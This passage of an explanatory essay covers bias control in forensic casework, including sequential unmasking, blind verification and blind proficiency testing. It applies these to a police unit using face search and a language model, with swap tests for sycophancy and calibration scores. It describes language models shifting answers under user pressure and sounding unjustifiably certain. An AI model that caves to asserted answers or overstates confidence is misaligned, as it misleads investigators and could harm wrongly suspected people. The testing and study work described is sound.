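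In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarise and answer a critical commentary by Kukucka and Quigley-McBride. The critics' main objection was that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information altogether, not present it later. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that forensic psychologists usually cannot exclude information, because they have little guidance about what is relevant and, in Germany, must by law assess each case individually. The critics also objected that real assessors never learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that they gave it to all participants so that everyone would start from the same point. They accept the third criticism, that the design could not show how people's judgements changed along the way, and agree that future studies should test experts and the other parts of LSU-E.

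The critics are right that the experiment did not test the full procedure. Participants never recorded a provisional assessment before reading the irrelevant details, so they had nothing to revise or justify. But the group that never saw those details stayed closest to the scale, which supports withholding irrelevant information rather than delaying it in the hope that a better order will make it harmless.

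None of the research described here measured how often practising examiners made errors when they used the whole LSU procedure on items whose true source was known. Without that evidence, using LSU could itself create false certainty. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to limit bias, but that extra trust is justified only to the extent that the procedures work.

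### Experience in laboratories

Some laboratories have adopted LSU or related measures, and their experience is better evidence of whether these measures are practical than of whether they improve accuracy. The US Department of Justice reports that Costa Rica's forensic service has used LSU in its document examination section, along with training and blind proficiency tests, as a basis for wider use. A New Zealand agency introduced blind checking of bloodstain analyses after consulting managers and staff. *Contextual information management* explains that the agency wanted to disrupt existing work as little as possible, so only the checker works without the case information and the first examiner's notes.

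*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 blind firearms verifications at the Houston Forensic Science Center. They resolved all eight disagreements by discussion, without a third examiner. The blind checks uncovered differences that might otherwise have stayed hidden, but a discussion between colleagues is not blind, and the more senior examiner may prevail because of rank rather than the evidence.

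Houston also inserts invented cases into its examiners' normal work to test them. The supplies were expensive at first, but preparing the samples each year costs little compared with ordinary proficiency tests, except in toxicology. These costs do not include the time LSU would add to each real case.

### Objections from practice

A laboratory with one examiner has nobody else to filter the case file or verify a result blind. The examiner could still analyse the crime-scene print before opening the suspect's, and another laboratory could check difficult cases. But the examiner would have to avoid reading the rest of the file, including any police letter that came with the evidence. The claim that sequential unmasking costs almost nothing is more plausible for a large laboratory that can assign a second qualified person.

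Many examiners also see no need for such measures. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, the global survey that found a bias blind spot among forensic examiners, fewer than half supported blind testing.

Even supporters can disagree about which information is relevant. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the pathologist who performed the autopsy chose not to watch the widely seen video of Floyd's death beforehand, saying this would avoid bias. In a letter responding to Dror and Kukucka, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) argue that the circumstances before a sudden death in custody are an essential starting point for an autopsy and that nobody should hide them at any stage. They have a strong case, since what happened to a person can tell a pathologist where to look for injuries. But a pathologist could record the visible injuries first, watch the video and then decide what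 else to examine.

Freeman and Strömmer also propose checking for bias by imagining the same events with different people. If a large civilian had knelt on the neck of a small, handcuffed woman, would anyone hesitate to call her death a homicide? A fact that changes the answer when it should not, such as the attacker's job, is a source of bias. This check needs no extra staff, but it relies on the expert to notice and correct the bias.

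Linear sequential unmasking is even harder to apply at crime scenes. Dror and Kukucka want investigators to form a first impression from the scene alone, but according to *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026), a research review, it is unclear how this could work in practice. The review recommends that investigators at least keep systematic records of what they learn before and during the examination.

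The fixed order also carries a risk. People interpret new information based on what they already believe, and LSU is meant to ensure that the first belief comes from the evidence. But crime-scene evidence is often the lowest-quality item in the case. An examiner who misreads a smudged print might stick to that first guess, as people apparently did in the experiments with blurred photographs, and strict limits on revision would then preserve the mistake.

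Dror and colleagues accept that the suspect's print can reveal an oversight, so they would allow some changes. Recording low confidence at the start makes a later correction easier to justify. Forbidding changes to confident judgements is riskier, since an examiner can be confident and wrong. Dror and colleagues offer these limits as options, without evidence about which would lead to the fewest errors.

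## A sequence for human-AI casework

A police unit that uses a face search and a language model can borrow the main idea of linear sequential unmasking, which is to record a judgement before seeing anything that might bias it. The unit has more sources of bias to control than a fingerprint laboratory does, because a detective's suspicion can reach the examiner directly or through the prompt, the model's summary or the order of the candidate list.

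The burglary example, with some more invented details, shows how the procedure might work. A shop camera recorded a burglar's blurred face at about 02:10. The detective suspects Cole, a former employee with a burglary conviction. The unit plans to run a face search and have a language model summarise the case file, which contains statements, work rotas and phone records. An examiner will compare the faces, a verifier will repeat the comparison, and a case manager will control who sees what.

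The table shows how well researchers have tested each step. "Tested" means experiments have compared people or models with and without the step, whatever the result. "Partly tested" means experiments cover only part of the step or a rather different task. "Proposed" means the case for the step rests on reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
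| 1. Write down the question and the rival hypotheses before any search | Detective and case manager | Proposed |
| 2. Remove task-irrelevant facts and the preferred answer | Case manager | Tested |
| 3. Run the model in a fresh session, with "inconclusive" allowed | Case manager | Partly tested |
| 4. Record the model's first answer and confidence | Case manager | Partly tested |
| 5. Judge the faces before seeing scores or ranks | Examiner | Tested, with mixed results |
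| 6. Reveal further information one item at a time and log each change | Case manager and examiner | Partly tested |
| 7. Repeat the comparison blind | Verifier | Partly tested |
| 8. Pass on the first answer, the changes and the limits | Case manager | Proposed |

### Writing the question before the search

"Is it Cole?" is a poor question because it names only one hypothesis. A better version lists three: the man in the still is Cole, he is someone else in the police database, or he is not in the database. The last possibility is easy to forget, because a search returns a top candidate even when the man is not in the database.

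The detective also writes down why Cole is a suspect (the burglar knew the alarm code) and what would count against the suspicion, such as a record placing Cole elsewhere. The case manager keeps this note. If the detective later cites the face search as the reason for suspecting Cole, the note will show that the suspicion came before the search.

This step resembles the written criteria that Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysts. It might also have helped Angela Lipps. Fargo detectives would have had to write down that they wanted to identify the woman in the bank. They might then have asked whether anyone had searched for that woman's face or only for the photograph on her fake ID.

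### What the examiner and the model need to know

Next, the case manager decides what information each task requires. The examiner only compares faces, and the language model only uses the file to work out where people were at the time of the burglary.

| Information | Examiner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Camera type, distance and lighting | Yes | No |
| Work rotas, phone records and statements about the night | No | Yes |
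| Search ranks and scores | After the first judgement | No |
| Cole's burglary conviction | No | No |
| The detective's suspicion | No | No |

Cole's phone records are essential to the model's task but irrelevant to the examiner's. The model's input should also leave out the search result, because a summary that relied on it could lead the detective to count the same match twice.

This step has the strongest experimental support. Irrelevant stories changed toxicology students' verdicts, and users' unsupported claims changed language models' answers. In practice, irrelevant facts often arrive through routine paperwork. *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?* (2019) examined 97 forms that accredited US crime laboratories use to collect information for fingerprint comparisons. About one in six asked for potentially biasing information with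 no discernible relevance to the comparison. If a unit removes such questions from its form, no one has to black out the answers in every case.

Filtering can also introduce bias. A case manager who shares the detective's suspicion might leave out a rota that helps Cole. It is safer to give the model every document that covers the relevant half hour and keep a list of what the case manager withheld.

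### A neutral prompt in a fresh session

A detective in a hurry might write this pressured prompt:

> Cole broke into the shop. He's done it before and the face search found him. Summarise the file and confirm that he has no alibi, yes or no.

The case manager could write a neutral one:

> These documents concern four people, A, B, C and D. For each person, list every statement or record that bears on where they were between 02:00 and 02:30 on 6 May, with its page number. Then answer "at the shop", "elsewhere" or "inconclusive", and give your confidence as a percentage. "Inconclusive" is an acceptable answer. Include any evidence against your answer, and say what missing information could change it.

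The pressured prompt states the answer outright, which was the form of pressure that swayed models most in the experiment by Islam and colleagues. It also mentions the conviction and the search result, assumes that Cole has no alibi, and rules out an uncertain reply.

The neutral prompt doesn't reveal which of the four people the detective suspects. The other three are former employees who also knew the alarm code. The AI could still guess who the suspect is if the file contains far more about one person than about the others.

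Asking for the records separately from the verdict also helps the reader. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked facts in AI-generated sentences with different kinds of AI help. People over-relied on help that included the assistant's verdict and confidence, but not on help that showed only search results and extracts from the evidence. The detective should therefore read the list of records and write down a view before seeing the model's verdict.

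*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's leading answers made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

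The case manager runs the prompt in a new session, with no memory of earlier chats and no standing instruction to sound decisive. Earlier experiments support this precaution, because remembered misconceptions and runs of previous verdicts influenced models' answers. The benefit of letting the model answer "inconclusive" is less certain.

### Recording the model's first answer

The case manager saves the model's first answer before anyone replies to it. For Cole, the answer is "inconclusive", with 60% confidence. His phone was at home during the burglary, but no record shows whether he was there with it.

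The stated percentage is a poor guide on its own. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how decisive 16 models sounded with how consistent their answers were. For each question they collected 20 further answers from the same model and calculated how far these supported each claim in the original. The score for one answer was:

faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and consistency

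Suppose a model states without hedging that Cole was at home, which counts as a decisiveness of 1. If only 12 of 20 further answers agree, its consistency is 0.6. The gap is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the scores so that each level of consistency counted equally. A model that sounded certain or doubtful at random would score about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded certain even when their answers varied widely. With the best prompt for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Asking the models to express uncertainty helped, but the exact wording made little difference. The models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so current models may score differently.

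The case manager can therefore learn more by running the same prompt in ten fresh sessions and recording every answer. For Cole, seven sessions give "inconclusive" and three give "elsewhere". The case manager should fix the number of sessions in advance so that nobody can keep running more until they get the answer they want. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model may make the same mistake every time.

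### Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's answer?

The examiner's first judgement should not depend on the software's. Several experiments have tested whether people resist wrong AI advice better if they answer first, and the results conflict.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: answering before they saw the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking to see it.

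| When the AI was wrong | Followed its wrong choice of ingredient | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about as often with these designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%), compared with 42% for people without AI. The results combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much answering first helped on its own.

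*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On findings where the correct answer was least disputed, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

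The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their independence left them less accurate than the AI alone, which had an accuracy of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% for the two groups of radiologists.

The largest of these experiments found the opposite effect. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people online to predict from grades and personal details whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. When it was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up agreeing with it, compared with people who saw the prediction immediately.

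Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's answer. Another possible explanation is that some had made the same mistake as the AI and were reassured by its agreement. Shared mistakes also went uncorrected in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment. Spillner and colleagues' result is based on four wrong predictions, in a task with no real consequences for the participants.

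Other results are also inconclusive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which the joint performance of people and AI improved when people answered first. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal and report finding no difference in an earlier experiment of their own.

Judging first therefore doesn't reliably protect the examiner's final answer. The better reason to do it is that it preserves an independent answer. These experiments mostly scored what people decided after seeing the AI's advice. In the proposed sequence, the first judgement stays on record even if the examiner later defers to the software, so a reader can compare it with the software's result. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that combining human and AI ratings according to confidence was more accurate than using either alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues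 for combining independent judgements instead of giving people AI advice.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

The face search returns ten candidates, with Cole third. The case manager removes the names, ranks and scores, shuffles the photographs and numbers them. Before opening them, the examiner notes that the person in the still has a broad jaw and a hood over both ears, and that the image is too blurred to show the shape of the nose. The software locks this description. The examiner then compares the photographs, excludes eight and records "inconclusive" for photograph 2 and photograph 7, which shows Cole.

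The Dutch national police use a similar procedure for fingerprints. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how examiners there cannot see candidates' names and must lock their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. The examiners then mark in blue any feature they noticed only with the help of the suspect's print. This is an insider's account, since Riemen manages the police's fingerprint search system.

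The Dutch candidate list still showed scores when Gibb and Riemen wrote. They report that the police were considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, but say this needs more research. They worry that if 95% of true matches are ranked first, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

Evidence on shuffling candidates is limited, and shuffling did not reduce false matches in Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiment. If those examiners still expected the best candidate to come first, shuffling might work better when the laboratory announces it. There is more reason to hide scores in face searches, where Stewart and Kukucka's random scores may have affected how similar faces seemed.

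### Logging each change

The case manager now reveals further information, starting with whatever is most relevant and least biasing. A second camera caught the burglar from the side, so the examiner sees that frame before the search ranks and scores. The log entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information revealed | Frame from camera 2, 02:14 |
| Judgement before | Photograph 7: inconclusive |
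| Judgement after | Photograph 7: limited support for a different person |
| Reason | The left ear is now visible. Its lobe joins the cheek, while the lobe in photograph 7 hangs free. |
| Could the first frame have shown this? | No, the hood covered the ear |
| What could reverse the change | A sharper frame showing that a shadow hides part of the lobe |

The examiner then learns that the software ranked Cole third, and logs "no change". If the examiner had moved towards a match at this point, the log would show that the software's ranking, not the images, was the reason.

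*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. This distinction helps explain why the sequence needs a log as well as an early judgement. An examiner who judges the images first has looked at the evidence but may still defer to a high score. Having to write down a reason makes that deference harder, though not impossible, to hide. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend design tools that add this kind of friction, but the log itself is a proposal, and Oberlader and Verschuere's test of sequencing did not include one.

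### Blind verification and the final report

The verifier goes through the same steps with the photographs in a different order, without knowing what the examiner concluded. In the Dutch system, verifiers get a hint even though nobody tells them a conclusion. Once an examiner finds a possible match, the software sends that pair of prints to a separate queue, where two other examiners analyse it independently. They don't see each other's conclusions, but getting a pair from that queue suggests that a colleague has already seen a match. Cole's verifier avoids this hint by receiving all ten photographs. The unit should also send some searches that produced no match for verification, so that a request to verify doesn't reveal whether the examiner found one.

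The verifier concludes that photograph 7 is "inconclusive" even with the second frame. When Dutch examiners disagree, three more can study the print independently and then discuss it, and the most cautious opinion prevails if they still cannot agree. For Cole, the unit adopts the more cautious result but reports both:

> The overall result for photograph 7 is inconclusive. The examiner first judged it inconclusive, then found limited support for a different person after seeing the left ear in a second frame. The search rank and score did not change the examiner's judgement. A blind verifier found both frames inconclusive. The result has two limits: both frames are blurred, and we don't know how often this search makes errors on such images.

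This neither clears Cole nor supports arresting him. The detective should look for evidence that doesn't depend on Cole's face, such as whether anyone used his phone at home that night. A reader who received only "no match" or "possible match" would not know how little the images can show.

It is unclear whether busy detectives would read such a report carefully. The report supplies only information, but Osborne argues that reviewers also need the authority, time and training to challenge a tool, and that a signature at the end of a process is not meaningful oversight.

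### When the algorithm is better than the examiner

If an algorithm is more accurate than the people who use it, hiding its score could cause mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overrides added more than twice as many errors as they corrected. These figures imply that people using the system were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

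The sequence only delays the score, but if examiners revise their first answers as rarely as the radiologists did, the delay could have much the same effect as hiding the score. A better solution is to combine the two answers with a rule, so that the result does not depend on the examiner's willingness to revise the first one.

Suppose the algorithm is right about 97% of face pairs and the examiner about 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 78% of pairs, and when they agree they will be right 99.2% of the time. When they disagree, the algorithm will be right 89% of the time. The unit should then usually follow the algorithm, but the less accurate examiner has still helped it identify cases that need a closer look. An examiner who saw the algorithm's score first and copied it would not help identify those cases.

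In practice their mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The rule also requires knowing how accurate the algorithm is on similar images, which may be possible for passport photographs. But nobody has a reliable figure for a blurred still like the one of Cole's burglar, so the unit cannot assume that the algorithm is better.

### Time, trained habits and ways round the procedure

Judging first may take little extra time. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they diagnosed first. Spillner and colleagues' participants averaged 16.4 minutes when they answered first and 13.8 minutes otherwise. But the full sequence also needs a case manager and a verifier. A disputed Dutch fingerprint can involve eight examiners. The police often skip that last stage because other prints have already identified the same person, and the report then records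 their decision.

People can also go through extra steps without thinking. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a multi-step way of working with AI and found that it depended heavily on people making good decisions at the intermediate steps. An examiner who writes "inconclusive" every time just to reach the scores follows the procedure but gains nothing from it.

A fresh session removes what the user said earlier, but not the habits the model learned in training. A model that tends to accept whatever its documents imply may still lean towards guilt if a detective wrote most of the file. The ten sessions share those habits, so their agreement doesn't amount to ten independent opinions. A model from another developer may be a better check, but it could have learned the same habits.

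Operators may also avoid the procedure. The detective could put the pressured prompt to a chatbot on a personal phone, or mention Cole to the examiner in the corridor. Operators who dislike the procedure are more likely to avoid it, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

Software can prevent some shortcuts. The Dutch system blocks examiners from opening cases they have already worked on in another role and from handling cases from their own region. A police unit could similarly accept AI summaries only from sessions logged by its own system, which would record every session, including those with unwelcome answers. Software can't prevent remarks in the corridor, so examiners should log those too.

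### Which cases need the full sequence

The full sequence is worth the effort when the result could lead to serious harm, the evidence is ambiguous and nobody knows the error rate. Cole's case meets all three conditions. The need is even greater when the search first brought the suspect to police attention, because there may be little other evidence to expose a mistake.

For less serious decisions, an operator can use a neutral prompt in a fresh session, write down their own view before reading the model's verdict, and save both. This would be enough for deciding which of 40 hours of footage to watch first, since a mistake does little harm and watching the footage will reveal it. When an algorithm has a known, low error rate on good images, people might review only the cases near its threshold. Some evidence supports combining people and AI selectively. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision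 Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) found that people made better decisions when an algorithm gave advice only where it was likely to help than when it gave advice every time.

The Dutch police also put more work into prints that could prove more. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an attacker who fled from a flat into a hallway. A print in blood on the hallway wall would receive more work than one on the inside of the flat's door. Making that choice requires knowing the facts of the case, so the Dutch system gives the task to one examiner and keeps the facts from the others.

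If a lead from a quick search later becomes the main reason for requesting a warrant, the unit should run the full sequence with a new examiner and fresh model sessions, because the first examiner has already seen the score.

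## How to test whether confidence stays honest

A police unit or a company could use a swap test on the whole casework sequence or any single step. The tester takes cases with known answers, presents the same evidence both neutrally and under pressure, and records what changes. Because the evidence stays the same, any consistent difference must come from the pressure.

### The swap test

Suppose the unit has 400 pairs of photographs and knows which pairs show the same person. It could give each pair to a language model in five versions, each in a fresh session.

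| Version | What the tester adds | What the model's confidence should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Provide the starting point |
| Neutral repeat | Nothing | Vary only by chance |
| Right hint | "We're fairly sure", followed by the true answer | Stay the same |
| Wrong hint | "We're fairly sure", followed by the false answer | Stay the same |
| New evidence | A sharper photograph | Move towards the true answer |

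People may remember a pair, so each person should see only one version of it, chosen at random. With enough participants, every pair still appears in every version.

The tester should record the answer and the confidence separately, because pressure can change one without the other. *PARROT* (2025), a sycophancy test for language models, measures how much confidence the model loses in the right answer and how much it gains in the wrong answer that the user asserts. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a single measure, based on the scores a model gives two options just before it answers:

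push = preference for the user's answer with the remark − preference without it

The target is zero. A positive value means the model moved towards the user, and a negative value means it overreacted and moved away. Positive and negative values can average to zero, so the tester should also look at individual items. This measure captures only internal confidence.

Testing a person and a model together requires four groups. In the burglary example, half the readers would see the model's answer to a neutral prompt and half its answer to a pressured one. In each half, only some readers would know about the detective's suspicion. If readers' confidence rises only with the pressured prompt, the model's output is the cause, but if it rises only among readers who know about the suspicion, the cause is how they read that output.

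Each answer needs several readers, because people interpret hedging words differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore models both the average confidence readers perceive and how closely they agree.

### A baseline for changed answers

The flip rate is the share of answers that change after pressure. It overstates the effect if some answers would have changed anyway, so the tester needs to subtract a baseline:

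effect of pressure = flip rate with pressure − flip rate without pressure

If a model changes 30% of its answers after a hint and 12% when someone simply asks again, the hint accounts for 18 percentage points. The baseline can be high, as in some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure.

Flip rates also depend on which first answer the tester challenges. A model that says "match" in nine out of ten fresh sessions will occasionally say "no match". If the tester challenges that unusual answer, the model will probably return to "match" regardless of what the tester says. Huang and Zhang found this pattern in nine of ten models, and concluded that flip rates for unusual answers mostly measure a return to the model's usual view, not deference to the user.

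The tester should therefore ask each question several times in fresh sessions and challenge the most common answer. Even 21 identical answers don't prove that a model is certain, because it could still have up to about a 13% chance of answering differently next time.

### Why the operator must sometimes be right

The tester should choose at random whether each hint is right or wrong, and report the results for right and wrong hints separately. A model that ignores users completely would get a perfect score if every hint were wrong, and one that always agrees would look accurate if every hint were right. Right hints can also expose unjustified confidence, because a model may become more confident in a correct answer after a remark that contains no evidence.

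*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for when pushback improves accuracy. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the pushback, *k* the share of right answers it then abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive when *a* is below c / (c + k). Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, which puts the limit at 75%. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 12 points and loses 6, but if it starts at 90%, it gains 3 and loses 9. A test that includes only questions the model initially answered correctly would show the losses but not the gains.

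*Room to Reconsider* also found that the length of the model's reply determined whether pushback led mainly to sycophancy or to self-correction. One-word replies may therefore be a poor test of a model that normally writes out its analysis.

The version with new evidence would also show whether a model fails to use it, which Ma and colleagues found can happen after training against sycophancy.

### Four scores for confidence

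The simplest score is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = average confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence, but opposite errors can cancel out. A system that is 20 points overconfident on blurred images and 20 points underconfident on an equal number of sharp ones has an overall gap of zero.

Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence:

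expected calibration error = the sum, over all bands, of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so this score doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. It also cannot detect confidence that is calibrated but useless. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that had zero calibration error because it always reported 50% confidence and was right half the time.

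The Brier score compares each confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a system's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a system that always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, which gives it a score of 0.21. If it gives the same answers under pressure but states 90% confidence, its score worsens to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

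| | States 70% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The first Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. An accuracy test would show no change, yet the system now scores no better than one that always reports 50% confidence.

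In this example the Brier score rises by the square of the calibration gap (0.2² = 0.04), so small gaps have little effect on it. A 5-point gap would add only 0.0025. The score also combines accuracy with calibration, so a poor result could come from either or both.

Forensic examiners who report likelihood ratios (LR) need a different score, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-source pairs]

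An examiner who always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, scores 1. Lower scores are better. Misleading ratios can push the score above 1, and stronger ones raise it more. A ratio of 100 adds about 0.01 to the total for the first average if the prints come from the same finger, but 6.7 to the total for the second if they don't.

Suppose an examiner reports a ratio of 10 for every same-source pair and 1/10 for every different-source pair, which gives a Cllr of 0.14. After hearing about confessions, the examiner multiplies every ratio by 10, and the Cllr rises to 0.51. The same-source pairs still have higher ratios than the different-source pairs, so a test that checks only ranking would miss the exaggeration. But Cllr alone cannot show whether a poor score comes from exaggeration or from an inability to tell the pairs apart, and a few extreme errors can dominate it.

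### Known samples in ordinary casework

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Blind proficiency testing avoids this problem by presenting invented cases as real ones, as the Houston Forensic Science Center does. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes Houston's programme, which began in 2015. A separate quality team invents the case details and submits the evidence through the usual police channels. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers supply the prints, and the local database holds their records under false names. By 2018, the target was for test cases to equal 5% of each section's completed casework. The programme was still running in May 2025, when the Center's *Board Packet 05.09.25* (2025) listed an update on it.

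Convincing test cases were hard to make, and analysts recognized 51 of the first 901 they completed. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, and one found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test, charges them a dollar for a false alarm, and uses their reasons to improve later tests. A language model might notice similar clues, such as unusually tidy case files, so test files should include the errors and clutter of real ones.

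CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises results for 376 fingerprints in 144 test cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. This was mostly because the search software didn't return the right person. When it did, examiners missed the match only twice. The software placed the right person in the top ten only 41.7% of the time, below the 53.4% researchers would have expected from the prints' quality.

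Houston counts an examiner's work as satisfactory if the software never listed the source. That is fair to the examiner, but a perfect record therefore doesn't show how often the whole process finds the right person. A unit that combines a face search, a language model and an examiner should score the final report as well as each person's work.

Test difficulty also affects the results. An easy test probably understates the error rate in real cases, and a hard one may overstate it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that the president of a major test provider acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. Houston deliberately includes difficult firearms comparisons. A 1977 national study found that laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on declared ones.

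*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents Houston's programme as a source of the error rates that US courts need. But calculating an error rate requires deciding how to treat "inconclusive" answers.

### How to score "inconclusive"

In a commercial firearms test in 2023, 280 examiners compared bullets with samples from a known gun. Three of the bullets came from a different gun of a similar type. Of the 840 answers about those three, 161 were false matches, 272 were correct exclusions and 407 were inconclusive. The error rate depends on how the scorer treats the inconclusive answers.

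| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Correct | 19% |
| Left out | 37% |
| Wrong | 68% |

The test provider accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. Other scorers have left inconclusive answers out or counted them as errors. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes that US judges ordinarily consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit it, so the choice of scoring method can matter in court.

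*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical method that always answers "inconclusive". Its error rate is zero, but it is useless. If a laboratory judges examiners only by their errors, their safest strategy is to avoid difficult decisions, but if it penalises "inconclusive" too heavily, they will guess. One examiner in the 2023 test wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and reported the nearest definite conclusion.

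A scoring rule can make the trade-off explicit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and "inconclusive" earns 0. A definite answer then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 80%. If "inconclusive" also loses 4 points, even a wild guess is a better choice. The tester should choose the penalties to match the harm a mistake would cause, and tell participants in advance.

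Language models can follow such a rule to some extent. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to withhold an answer when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Changing the threshold changed how often they declined. The neutral and pressured versions should therefore use the same threshold, so that a difference in how often the model declines isn't caused by the threshold instead of the pressure.

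Researchers disagree about whether examiners should be allowed to answer "inconclusive". *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* argues that "inconclusive" is as definite a decision as a match or an exclusion. *How to make better forensic decisions* objects that it puts all the difficult comparisons into one category, which hides how well examiners can distinguish them. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* recommends asking examiners to rate their confidence in every judgement. A laboratory could report "inconclusive" to the court and keep the confidence rating for its own tests.

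Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing every outcome separately for same-source and different-source pairs. *Blind testing in firearms*, which covers 51 blind cases in Houston between 2015 and 2021, shows why this is useful.

| True answer | Match | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0% | 74% | 26% |

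Examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they were 2.4 times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the guns were different as when they were the same. In these tests, then, an inconclusive answer was weak evidence against a match. A lawyer who told a jury that the examiner "could not exclude" the gun might suggest the opposite. The ratio may differ in ordinary cases because Houston deliberately chose difficult items.

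Swofford and colleagues also separate accuracy from compliance. An inconclusive answer makes no claim about the source, so it is neither right nor wrong, but it can be inappropriate if the laboratory's written criteria called for a definite conclusion.

### The confidence figure depends on the question

A model's internal and stated confidence can differ, and neither replaces the other. Kumaran and colleagues found that models' confidence ratings for their own answers were worse than internal probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the ratings helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities.

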